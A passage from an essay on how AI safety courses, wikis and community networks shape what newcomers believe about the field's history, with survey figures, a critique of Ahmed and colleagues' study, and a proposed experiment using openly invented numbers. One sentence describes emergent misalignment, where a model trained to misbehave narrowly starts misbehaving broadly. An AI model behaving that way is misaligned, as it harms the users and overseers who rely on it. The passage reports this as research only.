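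Most of these critics think that a catastrophe from powerful AI is unlikely or avoidable, so they are arguing about the insiders' own question. People who think it is the wrong question, because AI already harms workers or minorities, hardly appear. A few rows come close to their view. The one on GPT-3 mentions that the model picked up racist and sexist content. The one on "safetywashing", a LessWrong writer's 2022 term for companies exaggerating their concern for safety, cites a commenter who says that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018. Insiders made this charge on their own forum before Gebru and Torres made nearly the same one about the language of safety.

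The omission of "Stochastic Parrots" is harder to excuse than that of "Gender Shades". The timeline covers GPT-2 and GPT-3 in detail, so its compilers were clearly interested in the risks of large language models. It also has a row for the people who left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper, and the news media covered it extensively.

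Even so, there is no evidence that the compilers considered the paper and rejected it. They also left out the preferences paper, which insiders admire, and most of their material for these years comes from forums and funders that paid little attention to Gebru, so for now it is fairer to say they missed it. The lack of a row for *The TESCREAL Bundle* is even weaker evidence of rejection, because the timeline covers so little of 2024.

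The compilers invite feedback on the page, so a reader could test this by sending them a row:

> *March 2021.* Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors publish "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", on the risks of ever larger language models. Gebru had left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Google says she resigned, and she says it fired her.

If they add it, the gap was probably an oversight. If they refuse, their reasons will show what they think AI safety covers.

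## Finding out what newcomers take from these works

Course organisers have often asked newcomers whether they have become more worried about AI or more likely to work on it. They have published far less on whether newcomers could say who started the field, or when. The evidence about what newcomers learn of the standard narrative is therefore indirect. It consists of how many people used the works, how those people changed over the same period, and what a few of them wrote afterwards.

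### How many people the works reach

Courses provide the most useful figures because participants have to turn up. In summer 2021 EA Cambridge accepted 168 of 258 applicants to AGISF, and about 120 of them attended at least three quarters of the discussions. One of BlueDot's founders later put the usual completion rate at about 75 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent for large open online courses. Participants who answered the 2021 feedback form reported spending 4.8 hours a week on the course, more than the required two hours of reading and ninety minutes of discussion, which suggests that they did the reading.

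For later years, Longterm Wiki's machine-written summary of BlueDot's site reports that "over 6,000 alumni work at major AI labs", governments and international organisations. The original claim was probably only that BlueDot has more than 6,000 alumni and some of them work in such places. According to the same summary, 25 percent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. These alumni took different courses in different years, so they didn't all read the same texts.

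University groups added readers whom BlueDot may not have counted. The AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT turned Ngo's curriculum into eight two-hour meetings and had participants do all the reading there. Their version then appeared on the AGISF website for other groups to use.

Visits to the reference sites are weaker evidence. A visitor to AISafety.info could carefully read its answer on who worries about AI and learn nothing about the field's origins. The EA Forum's wiki was little read in 2021.

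Citations show that some academics use the community's guides. The reference list of *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, includes a LessWrong post called "AI Safety and Neighboring Communities: A Quick-Start Guide, as of Summer 2022". *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong's users discuss AI risk, comes closer to repeating a standard narrative. It lists founding texts by Yudkowsky (2001), Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012). This list could have come from a wiki or from the references in Bostrom's paper.

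Even the vocabulary has not spread far outside the community. Only 21 percent of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence, which has an entry on both forum wikis. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them, and a survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

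### What participants reported

Most of the evidence on effects comes from surveys run by the people who taught the courses.

| Course | Who ran the survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGISF, summer 2021 | EA Cambridge | 83 of 168 participants (49%) | 42% more concerned about AI risk, 49% unchanged, 5% less concerned, 4% unsure |
| AGISF, summer 2021 | EA Cambridge | 15 of 28 facilitators (54%) | Three quarters thought someone in their group was likely to make a career of AI safety |
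| Harvard reading groups | The student organisers | About 45% at the start and 65% at the end | Average interest in an AI safety career rose from 4.7 to 7.4 |

The 42 percent in the first row is about 35 people. Another 85 participants didn't answer. If none of those 85 had become more concerned, the share among all participants would be 21 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 71 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't answer.

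EA Cambridge also asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and found an average increase of 10 percent. Participants estimated their likelihood both before and after the course on a single form at the end. This was sensible, because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get in, but it means the "before" estimates depend on how well people remember what they used to think.

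In the Harvard groups, about 40 percent of participants dropped out, and the organisers acknowledged that this probably accounted for part of the rise. It is possible to work out how much dropout would have to explain. Suppose nobody changed their mind and the less interested people simply left. For the remaining 60 percent to average 7.4, those who left would have needed a starting average of

(4.7 − 0.6 × 7.4) / 0.4 = 0.65

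on what was apparently a ten-point scale. People who had just joined a reading group on AI safety were surely more interested than that, so dropout alone is a poor explanation. The low response rates could still account for some of the rest, if the keenest people were the likeliest to answer the second survey.

*2022 AI Alignment Course: 5→37% working on AI safety* (2024), BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 participants, reports the largest effect. One of the course's stated aims was to motivate people to work in the field, so its organisers would have hoped for this increase. However, ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and new jobs appeared for people who had never taken a course. The employment figures also don't show what participants learned about the field's history, since someone can take a job testing language models without having any opinion on who founded AI safety.

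Participants' own written accounts are more informative about this. One person reported that, after the AGISF readings and some others, they knew the vocabulary, the main ways AI might cause a catastrophe and roughly what researchers were doing about it. They also found it easier to tell when prominent people disagreed. This person didn't mention the field's past.

In his summary, Reynolds, who took the course in 2021 and later facilitated it, credits a definition of intelligence to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the independence of intelligence and goals to Bostrom, and the tendency to seek power to Omohundro. These look like pieces of a standard narrative, but he copied the last two credits from an earlier post of his own, and Ngo's core readings covered the idea about power through Bostrom, so Reynolds may well have learned Omohundro's name elsewhere. He doesn't say who founded the field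 or what its turning points were.

Some participants finish a course with no firm view. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* recounts how its Finnish writer read material online, joined a local effective altruism group, attended a virtual conference and took part in AGISF. Afterwards the writer still felt they had no coherent opinion on AI safety and tried to work out why.

### Ahmed and colleagues on how the community sustains itself

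Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who had worked mostly on technology in China, became interested in the AI safety community as an outsider. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), which she wrote with four co-authors, examines how the community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. It appeared in *First Monday*, in the same special issue as *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

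They examined the community's web forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers, and its prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes their method as ethnography based on observing the forums, forecasting platforms and competitions.

Ahmed and her co-authors concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", which they define as one with clear shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The forums and career programmes bring people in, some of the newcomers produce research or forecasts, and this work gives the next newcomers something to read and discuss. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring their ideas with them. *Epistemic Norms* reports that the study also found that the community relies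 heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and shared jargon give it influence but may lead its members to think alike.

Courses play only a small part in this account, as one of several ways to develop careers. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues say that many people take a path close to this one. A standard narrative could also spread well along such a path, but the student is invented, and their beliefs about the field's past play no part in the story.

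The study's main limit here is that a community can keep itself going without changing what each member thinks. Ahmed gave examples of this in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She had met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. She also described computer science professors who accepted money from FTX's Future Fund so that they could teach less, without looking into the ideas behind it. It would be reasonable to count these people as members but a mistake to assume they were believers.

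The review process is another reason for some caution. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue, told Hendrix that the authors had reviewed one another's papers. The editors wanted to help work that had struggled to get published, partly because earlier reviewers had objected to its criticism of the AI community. The editors' complaint about those reviewers may be justified, but colleagues who share an author's concerns are less likely to ask whether the same evidence would fit an explanation more flattering to that community.

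Later papers have repeated the study's conclusions without testing them. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites it for the criticism that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism encourage ideological homogeneity and exclude outsiders. *Epistemic Norms* also cites it and offers rules to reduce the danger. Because both papers take the criticism from the study, the three are not independent evidence for it.

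Insiders seem to have said little in reply to the paper. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post received three comments, none of which disputed a finding. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't identify the main point, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) has some bearing on the claim that the community is one coherent body, though it was not a response to the study. It is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them what they expected to happen, which research would help most and what mistakes the community had made, and encouraged them to use their own judgment instead of deferring to others. Their answers differed more than an outsider might expect. This makes a single set of beliefs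 less likely, but it doesn't refute Ahmed and her co-authors, since people can share methods and still disagree about conclusions.

### Other ways to explain what newcomers believe

Even if most newcomers told the same story about the field in surveys, they might not have learned it from the courses and wikis. People who enrol could know it already. The BlueDot founder who reported the completion rates said most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied. In 2021 EA Cambridge also had funds to send every applicant a free book on the subject, whether or not they got a place, so someone who named Bostrom as a founder that autumn might have learned it from that book.

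Many people also encounter the field in other ways. The organisers of the 2021 course mentioned popular books, LessWrong, effective altruism, friends and Robert Miles's videos. Others may learn about the field at work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and someone who takes a job there could pick up its stories from colleagues without taking a course.

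University teaching can produce a different kind of newcomer, who takes a course for the credit, spends the term repeating recent experiments, and may learn a lot about AI safety without learning where it came from. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* describes a seminar that attracted 274 expressions of interest. The first assignment was to reproduce an experiment on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts to behave badly in others. Later assignments also involved reproducing important results. Harvard's course evaluation had 32 responses, from 49 percent of the class. Of these students, 22 cited the course's elective status as a reason for enrolling, and 14 cited a departmental requirement.

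Readers may also ignore the history they are given, or never come across any. AGISF's readings contained very little history. The timeline and the wikis contain more, but most visitors to a wiki presumably want to know what a term means.

A group's facilitator and other members may matter more than its reading list. In 2021 some AGISF groups shrank to almost nothing while others reading the same texts flourished. Several participants said that talking to people who took the subject seriously had made it seem less like science fiction, and one thought the community was probably the greatest benefit. A facilitator who had followed the field since 2010 could easily tell a whole founding story while discussing a 2021 paper, and participants would then leave the course with a narrative that none of the readings contained.

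### Insiders' worries about agreement and deference

Insiders have mixed feelings about giving everyone the same texts. The BlueDot founder thought it was a benefit, because people can discuss and criticise a field's ideas more easily once they have all read them. He also thought a curriculum passes on its designer's picture of the field, and he expected other people to explain the field differently. His argument is persuasive as long as people read the texts and other curricula appear.

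*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* raises the concern that members of reading groups skim the texts, remain confused and believe the conclusions anyway. It says that bad arguments then lead to useless research and put off machine learning experts, who spot the flaws immediately. The post also suggests, in defence of deference, that people might do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. That seems true of many jobs, but it is less reassuring if the same people go on to run reading groups.

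Some of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* also named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes. A participant in the 2021 course had come to a similar view by the end and thought the community needed more contact with other disciplines. *Now what?*, a LessWrong post on recruiting people to the field, argues that a newcomer who brings in two others seems to do more good than one who does research, but that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research. It proposes that recruiters use more of their own judgment.

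These worries are all about arguments and careers. Deference about history would be harder to notice, because a false belief about who first described a problem rarely spoils an experiment, and people in a reading group have little reason to correct it.

### A study that could tell the explanations apart

A simple study would ask people before and after a course to name the field's founders, its first important texts and its turning points, then ask rejected applicants the same questions. The rejected applicants could be a poor comparison group, though. For the 2021 course, EA Cambridge chose applicants who fitted its target audience, up to the number its facilitators could take, so the 90 people who missed out probably differed from the participants before the course began. They would also have been offered the free book, which could have affected their answers.

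A lottery among suitable applicants would solve the first problem. It could assign them to the full course, the readings without the meetings, or a waiting list. Everyone would answer in their own words, because a list of names to choose from would give away the answers. They should be allowed to write "I don't know" and should be asked where they learned what they did know. The researchers would also have to follow up with the people who dropped out.

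Suppose they decide in advance to count anyone who names at least two of Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom as founders. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group (100 people each) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full course | 30% | 62% |
| Readings without meetings | 30% | 45% |
| Waiting list | 30% | 37% |

The waiting list rose by 7 points without any course, perhaps because of podcasts or the news. The full course ended 25 points above it, and the readings alone ended 8 points above it. To see whether chance could explain these gaps, the researchers can calculate a 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two groups of size *n*, where *p* and *q* are the shares who gave the expected answer:

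margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

This is about 13 or 14 points for both comparisons. The course as a whole therefore made a difference, but the effect of the texts alone is uncertain. If that effect were 8 points, the study would need nearly 600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. BlueDot trains enough people that it could probably find that many, but a student group could not.

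If all three groups began at 70 percent and stayed there, that would suggest people had learned the narrative beforehand. If the figure rose as fast among people on the waiting list as among those taking the course, that would suggest a cause outside the course. Large differences between groups that read the same texts would point to the facilitators, particularly if the organisers had assigned people to facilitators at random.

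Naming two founders also doesn't show that someone believes a whole story. The researchers should compare participants' answers using the same measure of shared inclusion used for timelines and reading lists. If one person names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Good, and another names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell, they share two of the four names, or 50 percent. A course that taught a standard narrative would raise this figure for texts and turning points as well as for people.

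An easier test, which needs no lottery, is possible because Ngo replaced Hubinger's paper with Langosco's in 2022. Someone could ask participants from 2021 and 2022, "Who first described how a system can learn the wrong goal?" If the texts shape what newcomers believe, more of the 2022 group should answer Langosco. If facilitators matter more, both groups should tend to answer Hubinger, whose paper most facilitators would have known. By now many participants will have read both papers or forgotten them, so it would be better to ask within a few weeks of the next time BlueDot replaces an older text with a newer one.
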